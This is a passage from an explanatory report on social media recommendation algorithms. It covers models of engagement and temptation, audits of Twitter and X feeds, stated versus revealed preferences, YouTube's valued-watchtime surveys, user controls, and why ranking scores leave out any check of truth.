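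In the first phase of a session, the reflective self wants to stay. After each item, it has had enough with probability 1 − q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second phase, the reflective self wants to leave but can do so only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, so the average number of extra items is p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p). These extra items bring no benefit, so the net benefit of each is −W.

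Adding the phases together gives the mean session length T and the mean net utility S:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing what usually happens once it is open. If S would be negative, the person doesn't open it, and both quantities are zero.

Take v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The person wants 10 items on average and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in total. Now let the platform make its content more moreish and change nothing else:

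| p | Extra items | Mean length of a session | Net utility | Length the platform observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.833 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | −4 | 0 |

When p rises from 0 to 0.8, sessions grow by 40 per cent and the user loses 80 per cent of the benefit. The benefit reaches zero at p = 5/6. Beyond that point a far-sighted user stops coming, so the 19-item session in the last row would never take place. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that when only p varies, the content that maximises engagement always gives the user zero net utility.

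### How a well-meaning platform does harm

The platform in this model has no advertisers and aims only to make its users happy, but it can observe T and not S. If p is always zero and each item has the same value, longer sessions mean happier users, so maximising T is a reasonable policy. The harm comes from applying that policy when p is not zero. A volunteer who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed for users' benefit would make the same mistake if the plug-in could measure only their behaviour.

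A platform can't tell from session length whether a change is good or bad for the user. In the example, sessions also reach 14 items if p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.93, but the user's net utility is then 7 instead of 1. The full distribution of session lengths doesn't help either, because p and q affect it in exactly the same way. For example, if v = 3 and W = 1, switching from content with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 to content with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9 lowers net utility from 16 to 1 but leaves the distribution unchanged.

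Platforms choose content by features they can observe, such as topic and format, and each choice brings some combination of the hidden quantities p, q and v. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the content manifold, and compare different manifolds to different kinds of food. A salad may stay healthy when it is made more appealing, but the most appealing candy may be the least healthy.

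Some moreishness can be worth having, because exciting content is often also good. Suppose that v rises along with p, so that v = 1.5 + p, with q and W as before. The formulas then give:

| p | Mean length of a session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.68 (best for the user) | 12.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.93 (most engagement) | 24.3 | 0 |

Raising engagement helps the user until p reaches 0.68. Each further increase does harm, but the platform sees session length rise steadily throughout.

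Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the most useful, it is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. The second case can occur even when users have no impulsive self. A clear repair guide with a value per item of v = 3 and a continuation probability of q = 0.5 takes two items on average and yields (3 − 1) × 2 = 4. A padded series with v = 1.3 and q = 0.9 takes ten items on average and yields (1.3 − 1) × 10 = 3. Maximising engagement would select the padded series, and it would rank the 20-second boiler clip low for the same reason.

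A menu gives the reflective self better options than a single stream does, but it also gives the impulsive self more chances to be tempted. If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of tempting someone, five thumbnails have a 67 per cent chance that at least one will. In the model with menus, the menu size that maximises engagement tends to be larger than the size that is best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues found exceptions.

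### Evidence from outside the session

A platform can learn more from other kinds of behaviour. If it adds a suggested break to the feed, people who still want more will carry on, while people who were only hooked will often leave. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, moreishness is a likely cause. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking people after a session how they feel about it.

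With v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the model implies an average net utility of roughly 0 for sessions of 14 items and roughly 4 for sessions of 30, because people who stay very long are often those who wanted a lot. In a survey, the heaviest users of that day's feed would therefore appear the happiest, even though they would be better off on average if p were 0. To detect the harm, the platform would have to compare two versions of its feed, because comparing long and short sessions within one version could make the harm look like a benefit.

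Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to infer utility from when people come back. They were working at Meta, and they objected that the earlier model makes people either visit or quit, when real users can also visit more or less often. In their model, the rate λ at which a person opens the app at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [a₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

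where μ is a background rate and the sum runs over past visits t′. Each past visit adds two pulls to return. One, of size a₁, comes from moreish content and the other, of size a₂, comes from useful content. The moreish pull fades faster, so β₁ is greater than β₂. If time is in days, β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 0.1, then after three days less than 1 per cent of the moreish pull remains, compared with 74 per cent of the useful one.

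Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the timing of visits is enough to distinguish satisfaction from mere consumption. They tested the method only on synthetic data, so whether real habits fade as their model assumes is an open question. They also say that the model leaves out long-term addiction, in which people return regardless of how previous visits went. Someone who left a job site because they found work would look dissatisfied under this method.

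### The case for trusting what people do

What people say they want is also unreliable. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* gives the standard examples of diners who say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger, and residents who want independent bookshops in town but buy their books online. People can state a preference without having to act on it, and their answers can make them look good. Researchers have measured gaps between what people engage with and what they say they want, but a gap alone doesn't show which of the two is misleading.

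People might also not watch a feed built entirely on their good intentions. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall that one of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first Netflix DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

Their model gives every option a level of enrichment, meaning its real value to the person, and a level of temptation, meaning its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two. Here is a case with invented numbers, in which the weights are 0.25 for enrichment and 0.75 for temptation:

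| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious lecture | 8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Popular-science show | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat video | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Online gambling, off the platform | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |

If the platform recommends only the lecture, the person gambles and gets an enrichment of 0. If it recommends the cat video, they watch it and get 1. If it recommends the popular-science show without the cat video, they watch the show and get 5. If it recommends both, they choose the cat video, so in this model adding an option can make someone worse off.

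Anwar and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 artificial users. When the alternatives outside the platform were more tempting and less enriching than its own content, a recommender that used clicks did better for users than one that used ratings, simply because it kept them on the platform. When the alternative is less tempting but more enriching, such as studying for an exam, the platform would serve the user best by being dull. Knowing what people will choose is useful in both cases. Their own method did best overall by combining choices with ratings, although its test on real film ratings used simulated clicks. They think the model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where people consume a post almost as soon as they see it.

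Sugden's more basic objection is that economists have no empirical grounds for calling one of a person's inconsistent preferences "true" and another "biased". Suppose someone wins a prize and can take either €100 or an even chance of €250 or nothing. They may find the gamble attractive if they think of both options as gains, but refuse it if they think of the €100 as already theirs, because they would then be risking it for a chance of €150 more. Sugden says it would be a mistake to ask which of these is the person's real preference.

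The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. But someone who regrets at breakfast the videos they watched the night before may have forgotten how tired they were, or may be ashamed of liking something their friends look down on. A platform that overrides their choice to watch is being paternalistic, because it puts its own view of their interests above their behaviour. This is a good reason to be cautious about correcting people's choices, but a weaker defence of ranking by watch time, which also favours one self, the one that kept watching.

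Sugden sees more merit in a method he calls regularisation. The decision-maker builds a consistent measure of welfare that broadly matches people's actual choices, and presents any departures from those choices as its own value judgments. He has public bodies such as health services in mind. A platform following the same principle might announce that it gives less weight to viewing started by autoplay, without claiming to have discovered what its users truly want.

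Users can also try to correct the feed themselves. In Shirali's model, the reflective self decides whether to start an item and the impulsive self decides how long to stay with it. If distracting songs hold a listener twice as long as calm ones, the listener has to refuse them more than half the time before a platform that maximises listening does better by recommending calm music. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Only people who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and the others end up serving the platform's goal. A small, deliberate effort, such as an extra click to signal disinterest, makes the feed considerably easier to steer.

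Some evidence suggests that personalisation helps people overall. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings brought substantial gains in consumer surplus over a uniform bestseller list, though some people gained much more than others. Economists usually estimate consumer surplus from what people choose, so such a study can show that people found options they preferred when choosing. Showing that they were satisfied afterwards requires the four premises.

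The two-selves model itself gives conditions under which engagement is a good proxy. If p is never above a small number α, and the value of every item lies within β of some v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2βT* + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T* is the mean session length with the content that is best for the user. With α = 0.05, β = 0.02, v₀ = 1.5 and T* = 10, the loss is at most 0.48, out of a net utility of about 5. If β were 0.2 instead, the limit would be about 4.1, so the guarantee would be nearly worthless even though hardly anything on the platform was moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open how the content of existing platforms compares with these conditions.

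## What people say they want, compared with what feeds give them

The most direct way to learn whether a feed gives people what they want is to show them its posts and ask. These answers are called stated preferences. If engagement is a good guide to what people want, they should say they want posts from an engagement-ranked feed more often than posts from a simpler one.

### An audit of Twitter

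In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, hiding the page so that nobody could read ahead. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered the same questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

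The newest tweets serve as the baseline because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets under any ranking, so the audit measures what the algorithm adds. An increase in anger would not by itself show that the algorithm gave people tweets they didn't want. Someone might love the angriest tweets from the accounts they follow and have no way to request more of them, which is why the survey covered every tweet.

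| Measure | Algorithm compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Author is hostile to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political out-group | −0.17 |

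A standard deviation measures how spread out a set of scores is. If two sets of scores follow bell curves 0.18 standard deviations apart, a random score from the higher set is higher than a random score from the lower one about 55 per cent of the time. At 0.75 standard deviations, the figure is 70 per cent.

Overall, people liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better than the newest tweets from accounts they followed, but for political tweets they preferred the newest. The overall gain looks small compared with the algorithm's effect on usage. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, people whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day.

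Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test whether their rankings bring people back. But readers reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. The sample was younger than Twitter's users in general and more Democratic (56 per cent against 43 per cent). Participants also had to consider every tweet, including many that someone scrolling would have skipped.

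The team then used the answers to build a third feed for each person. They scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, and filled the feed with the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in the algorithm's feed. But almost all the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostile tweets became rarer mainly because attacks on the reader's own side fell, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference may therefore reinforce views that people already find agreeable.

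That risk may depend on how ties are broken and which tweets are available to rank. Tweets could receive only three possible scores, so many tied. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility towards the out-group fell sharply and readers did not see more of their own side. The pool of tweets was also tiny, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it, so it may have held few civil tweets from opponents that a reader would have welcomed. On Facebook, by contrast, Agan and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may endorse their political loyalties on reflection, in which case asking them to reflect will not weaken those loyalties.

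### Values and replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values instead of their opinions of particular posts. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The study used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and tolerance. Participants said how much each value mattered to them, and a language model scored how strongly each post in their feeds expressed it.

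A browser extension collected the posts in each person's "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. The team used these to estimate which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. This measures amplification, the extra exposure a ranking gives an item compared with a stated baseline, here the posts from followed accounts.

Posts about obeying rules, tradition and the security of society got the largest boosts. Posts expressing care for others, dependability or concern for equality lost exposure. The team then correlated each person's ranking of values with the ranking in several sets of posts. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

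| Values compared with the person's own | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| In posts from followed accounts | no party difference | no party difference | 0.302 |
| Amplified by the ranking | −0.229 | −0.041 | −0.150 |
| In posts the person liked | 0.254 | 0.222 | – |
| In posts the person reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 | – |
| In posts the person replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 | – |

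People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking favoured posts that did not. In a second study to check this result, the correlation between users' values and those the ranking amplified was −0.199 for Democrats but slightly positive, at 0.037, for Republicans. The evidence of misalignment is therefore stronger for Democrats than for users in general.

The last three rows contain the paper's explanation. People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but replies did not follow this pattern, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded actions, but X weights them heavily. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count 27 times as much as a predicted like, and in the August 2026 weights it counted ten times as much. If Democrats tend to reply to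 posts they object to, the ranking will show them more such posts, and they will reply to those too.

This loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The personal data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and the 6.8 per cent that were replies would be about 65 actions. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. They also report that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A ranking that learns from everyone's engagement could therefore favour those posts even for a Democrat who never replies.

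Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from the university where much of the research team worked, describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This claim is too broad, because users tended to like and repost content that matched their values, and likes and reposts made up over 90 per cent of the actions.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since given some support to the reply explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a post in which Bier called the reply predictor the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait. Bier added that in July 2026 X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, the feeds that the study recorded in 2024 are a poor guide to X today,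 but they are still useful evidence of what a heavy weight on replies can do.

A mismatch between a feed and someone's values is also weaker evidence of dissatisfaction than the person saying they didn't want a particular tweet. A nurse may value caring above everything else and still open X for football transfer rumours. The survey in the Twitter audit would record that the nurse wanted the rumours, while the value comparison could count them as misaligned.

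### Reading the news

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examined stated and revealed preferences in the same people, American social media users aged 19 to 24. Each participant had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers judged a post's quality by its source's reliability rating from the company NewsGuard.

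Participants gave significantly more coins to the reliable sources but did not engage with them more. In a later interview, they arranged 15 posts into a feed for an imaginary young person. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly shuffled feeds did, and had more trustworthy sources at the top.

The final sample was only 20 people, and the researchers had excluded the four who showed no gap, because they wanted to interview people who had one. The test for a gap was also easy to meet, since a participant only had to engage with a low-quality post after giving that type of post no more than one coin. Participants had ten coins for eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, so someone who spread their coins almost evenly and tapped on one dubious headline could qualify. The study is more useful for learning how people explain the gap than for estimating how common it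 is. One participant had liked a single conspiracy post and then received many more.

The feeds that participants built in the interviews mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking did, which seems to contradict the Twitter audit. But they were designing a feed for someone else and explaining their choices to a researcher, so they may have asked for more balance than they would want to read themselves.

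Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommenders based on people's actual preferences with recommenders based on their ideal preferences. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to, then trained one set of models on each kind of answer. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. Most then received a personal recommendation from the remaining ten, while a control group got a random article.

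Participants could choose between the recommended article and a random one, but everyone ended up reading the recommendation, so the ratings do not come only from people who were keen on it. These are the results for the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of model would have picked different articles, with ratings out of 7:

| | Picked for "actual" preference | Picked for "ideal" preference |
|---|---|---|
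| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the "actual" picks more, but rated the "ideal" picks higher by 0.39 points out of 7 on time well spent and 0.71 on feeling better off. If satisfaction means a judgment made on reflection, rather than enjoyment, the "ideal" model served them better.

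Both models beat the random article on every measure, so even the "actual" picks gave people something they valued. The "actual" model learned from what people said they felt like reading, not from a log of clicks, so it was not quite an engagement ranking. Reading one article for a study also differs greatly from using a feed for a year.

### From clicks to "valued watchtime"

Platforms have long known that engagement can mislead, and YouTube tried to correct for it. The site originally recommended videos based on how many clicks they got. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to suggesting a television programme because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing.

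In a 2021 account of its system, YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan keeps clicking on promising titles, but each video shows somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. YouTube added watch time in 2012 so that watching 20 minutes of highlights would count for more than watching a few seconds of a disappointing video, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent.

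Watch time can also misrepresent what viewers value. The 2021 account mentions late nights of random videos that the viewer could have spent learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking people to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five. According to PPC Land, Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, described another case in September 2026: a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes.

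YouTube doesn't survey most viewers about most of what they watch, so it uses a model trained on the survey answers it has collected to predict how everyone else would have answered. It checks the predictions against real answers that it kept out of the training data.

Valued watchtime excludes regretted viewing, but it still measures viewing time. Suppose that a 20-second clip on resetting a boiler has a 95 per cent chance of a high rating, and a padded 12-minute video on the same subject has a 40 per cent chance. The expected valued watchtime is 0.95 × 20 = 19 seconds for the clip and 0.4 × 720 = 288 seconds for the video. A feed ranked by this number alone would put the longer video first, even though most viewers would not rate it highly.

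YouTube ranks videos by several metrics. Beaupré said that no metric is a good indicator of value on its own, and that the weights change with the person, the device and the moment. Time spent may matter more on a television, while a like or dislike may matter more on a phone, where it takes less effort. Varying the weights makes sense, but it leaves outsiders no fixed formula to test. The ranking also depends on which buttons YouTube provides, and in June 2026 the company replaced the dislike button on Shorts, its short videos, with a heart.

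YouTube acknowledges that some viewers may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, and it uses separate classifiers to demote these videos.

### Predicting answers that nobody gave

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using surveys about individual items in this way. One reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with the real answers, although some models did better.

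A model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in those answers (0.2 squared). If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, then for two posts chosen at random, the one with the higher prediction also gets the higher answer 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

A weak predictor can still be useful when there are many posts to choose from. If the platform showed only the top tenth of posts by predicted answer, their average real answer would be about 0.35 standard deviations above the average for all posts. That is roughly twice the gap that the Twitter audit found for political tweets. Perfect predictions would raise the figure to 1.75, so the model achieves about a fifth of the possible gain. The gain would be smaller in a real feed, where the ranking also depends on predicted clicks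 and comments.

Some of the difficulty comes from the survey answers. People rarely give anything below 4 on a five-point scale, which leaves the model little variation to learn from. A post can be "worth your time" without being especially good. One YouTube survey addressed this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". People also respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some users than for others, and that its performance varied by subject, such as between cats and politics.

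Companies can also choose a survey question for the answers it will produce. Platforms have tried different wordings until the responses matched their existing quality scores. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a company can find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. A survey chosen this way can't independently confirm that users share the company's view of quality.

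Predicted survey answers have nevertheless changed what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added the predicted answer to "is this worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Several platforms also said that at least one of their survey models correlated with people staying on the platform long term, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

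### Why overall satisfaction barely moves

Most changes to ranking have no effect that a company can detect by asking people how satisfied they are with the platform as a whole. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. Effects on broader outcomes, such as well-being and political polarisation, are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months.

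Dilution is probably one reason a better ranking can have little effect on overall satisfaction. Suppose a new ranking replaces two posts in every hundred with posts that people rate half a standard deviation higher. The average post improves by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 standard deviations. Overall satisfaction will probably change even less, because it also depends on the advertisements, the user's friends, the day's news and whether the app crashed.

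Detecting an effect this small takes a very large survey. Each group needs about 15.7 / d² answers to give the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups. A difference of 0.05 therefore requires roughly 6,300 answers per group, and a difference of 0.01 requires 157,000. If 2 per cent of people reply, detecting the smaller difference requires surveying nearly eight million users per group. Only the largest platforms can run such a test, and they can't do it for every adjustment.

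Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the 2018 change, comparing users who had it with a group that had gone six months without it, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey would probably have detected an effect as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. The change is therefore unlikely to have greatly helped or harmed the people in that experiment on average.

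An average can hide a large effect on a few users, since a 1 per cent change across all users may be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of them and no change for the rest. Videos about dieting are harmless to most viewers but may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Experiments on individual users also miss the effect of publishers adapting to a new ranking, because both the treatment and control groups then see the altered posts.

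A company that wants to know whether its feed is serving people will usually learn more by asking about a particular experience, or about the last session, than by asking whether they are happy. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent but had no effect on general well-being. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but found it quite difficult to raise their well-being.

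### Judging by returns, chosen values and interviews

Return visits offer a way to gauge satisfaction without surveys. Beaupré described YouTube's objective as long-term value, which the company judges by whether people come back and feel they got value from the platform. This measure is appealing because someone deciding on Tuesday morning whether to open the app is no longer absorbed in Monday night's videos. The two-selves model relies on the same idea.

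When someone watches 30 videos on Monday and comes back on Tuesday, the platform has only one return visit from which to judge all 30 videos. The method of Agarwal and colleagues therefore has to assume that useful content keeps bringing people back for longer than other content does. Khambatta and colleagues found that people were slightly more inclined to use the service again after an "ideal" recommendation, by 0.18 points out of 7. This fits the assumption, but the study measured what people said they intended to do, not whether they returned.

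Another approach is to let users say which values their feed should favour. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used the same 19 values as the study of X. A language model, GPT-4o, scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. A post's score is the sum of weight times expression:

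score(i) = Σ_v w_v × e_iv

where w_v is the user's weight for value v and e_iv is how strongly post i expresses it. Take a user who sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post about volunteers at a food bank that expresses caring at 5 and achievement at 1 scores 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. A post boasting of a promotion, with caring at 0 and achievement at 6, scores −3. The language model's scores were slightly closer to the average human judgment than a typical individual annotator's were.

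In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side. One kept X's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value that the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. Participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1 per cent of trials, where guessing would give 50. Their success rate ranged from 100 per cent when the value was preserving nature to 47.1 per cent when it was avoiding upsetting others.

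In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report that recognition fell from 72.6 per cent with one active value to 61.5 per cent with several. Across 188 of the resulting feeds, the average rank correlation with X's order was 0.06, so the two rankings put about 53 per cent of pairs of posts in the same order, barely more than chance.

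In both experiments, people could recognise the values in a feed, which they must be able to do for the sliders to be useful. But the main task was to identify the feed, so the results do not show that people like it better. X had also already selected the posts, so the sliders could hardly restore a value that it had filtered out. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers of values, a concern that the rebuilt feeds in the Twitter audit also raised.

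Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked people which feed they preferred. They started from the premise that people find it hard to say in advance what they want. For example, someone might ask for sports news and realise only after seeing a page of soccer that they meant American football and baseball. In the study, 400 people first described a feed in their own words. About half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the purpose, subjects, tone and style they wanted. A language model turned each description into a feed of posts from the social network Bluesky, and each person compared their two feeds.

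Of those who did the interview, 48 per cent preferred the feed it produced, 29 per cent preferred the one based on their original description, and 23 per cent had no preference. They liked 56 per cent of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22 per cent, compared with 50 and 28 per cent in the other feed. They also rated both feeds more harshly than other participants rated theirs, perhaps because the questions had made them more particular.

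The comparison was with a feed that the user had described, so we can't tell from it how either feed would fare against a large platform's engagement ranking. Asking users what they want can also narrow a feed, just as inferring it from clicks can. Some of the people who disliked the interview feed called it extremely repetitive. They had specified their tastes so precisely that few posts qualified, and the system filled the space with whatever was left.

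### Controls that few people use

All of these methods except return visits require some effort from users, and few people use even the controls they already have. Between 1 and 10 per cent of Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed, according to research from 2022. Facebook users used negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones.

Low use of a platform's controls is poor evidence that people are content with what they get, and treating it as approval repeats the mistake of treating viewing as approval. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72 per cent of users hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35 per cent left it on when it was the default. Another platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold with measures such as prompting people and putting the control on every item.

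Even rare complaints are useful if a model can generalise from them. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from low-effort signals such as a tap on the X in the corner of a post. Cunningham and colleagues report that using it in the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3 per cent and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent. But some people report or block accounts to push them down in other people's feeds. Platforms respond by capping any one user's influence or by giving users trust scores.

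In 2025 and 2026, platforms launched language-based controls, which let people describe the feed they want in ordinary words. The workshop had discussed the idea before these launches. A written request lets users ask for things that a fixed menu leaves out, but participants doubted that people who ignore a button would write to an assistant. The system would also need to know enough about each post to act on the request.

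Half of the participants in Popowski and colleagues' study got written advice instead of an interview. They were advised to consider what the feed was for, how they wanted to feel while using it and what to leave out, and then to describe their feed again. Of this group, 33 per cent preferred the new feed, 28 per cent the old one, and 37 per cent had no preference. Several said that the two feeds looked much the same because they had hardly changed their descriptions.

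## What checking content would mean, and why ranking scores leave it out

Surveys, sliders and written requests give a platform better evidence of what a person wants, but they don't show whether a post is true. A platform might check what it shows people for at least five different properties, and people arguing about "bad content" often switch from one to another.

| Property | What has to hold | Evidence a platform can use |
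|---|---|---|
| Relevance | This person is likely to engage with the item | Their past behaviour |
| Satisfaction | This person judges, on reflection, that it was worth their time | Survey answers, return visits |
| Compliance | The item breaks none of the platform's rules | Moderators' decisions, policy classifiers |
| Quality | The item is well made, original or useful, whoever is viewing | Raters' scores, spam and clickbait classifiers |
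| Truth | The item's claims are correct | Documents, measurements, witnesses, expert knowledge |

Relevance and satisfaction depend on who is viewing, while the other three belong to the item. An item can easily do well on one of the five and badly on another. A post giving a stranger's home address may be true and still break the rules on privacy. A phone video of a flood can be accurate but badly shot, and a well-made documentary can argue that NASA faked the moon landing.

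Verification means checking an item's claims, source or origin against evidence other than how people react to it. The origin is often easier to check than the claims. Cunningham and colleagues count scores for copied or inauthentic material as quality metrics, and a platform can compute those scores without knowing anything about the item's subject. It may establish that a video is original footage from the person who posted it and still not know whether what that person says in it is right.

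### The satisfied flat-earther

The hard case for ranking by satisfaction is YouTube's own example of a viewer who is very satisfied by flat-earth videos. Suppose YouTube could measure satisfaction perfectly, and this viewer had a 95 per cent chance of being satisfied by a flat-earth film and a 30 per cent chance with a lecture on satellite orbits. A feed ranked by satisfaction would put the film first, and a better survey would not change the order, because the prediction is already correct.

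This viewer might want to know the truth and be dissatisfied on learning the facts. Satisfaction could reasonably be defined as the judgment a well-informed person would make on reflection. But a platform that adopted this definition would have to verify content, because it would need to know the facts to predict that judgment.

Satisfaction is a fair guide to accuracy when viewers can quickly test what they have been told. If a clip on resetting a boiler is wrong, the boiler stays cold and the viewer gives the clip one star. But believing in a flat Earth rarely causes anyone trouble, and a person who tries to treat diabetes with lentils may discover the mistake months after answering a satisfaction survey. Most news and history is also hard for viewers to test. YouTube makes roughly the same distinction. It considers clicks, watch time and surveys good enough for music and entertainment,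 and says that the quality of information matters most for news and science.

YouTube also reports that such viewers are rare. People upload far more videos saying the Earth is flat than saying it is round, but the flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. So ranking by satisfaction would probably not fill everyone's home page with them. But a personalised feed is designed to find the few people who like an unusual video, so it could still recommend flat-earth videos to those viewers.

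### Three senses of "does not verify"

Someone who complains that a feed does not verify content may mean that the ranking score has no term for whether the content is true. This is accurate for the weighted sum described earlier, in which every term is a prediction about the viewer.

They may instead mean that the company checks nothing, which is usually wrong. Most checks happen outside the sum, as filters that remove a post or demotions that lower its score. How much a demotion changes the ranking depends on the engagement weights. In the worked example from the start, the claim about the mayor scored 0.45 and the holiday photograph 0.25. If a check halves the claim's score, it falls to 0.225 and the photograph ranks first. But if the company had given replies a weight of 15 instead of 10, the claim would have scored 0.75 and the photograph 0.30, and the claim would still rank first after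 halving, at 0.375.

X applies visibility rules alongside its ranking. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August 2026 code, X can show a post, put it behind a warning screen or drop it. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow face 26 extra checks, partly because X tunes some spam detection to catch as much as possible, which causes more false alarms. A false alarm does less harm when it hides a stranger's post than when it hides one from an account the viewer follows. X can therefore drop a post from recommendations and still show it to the author's followers.

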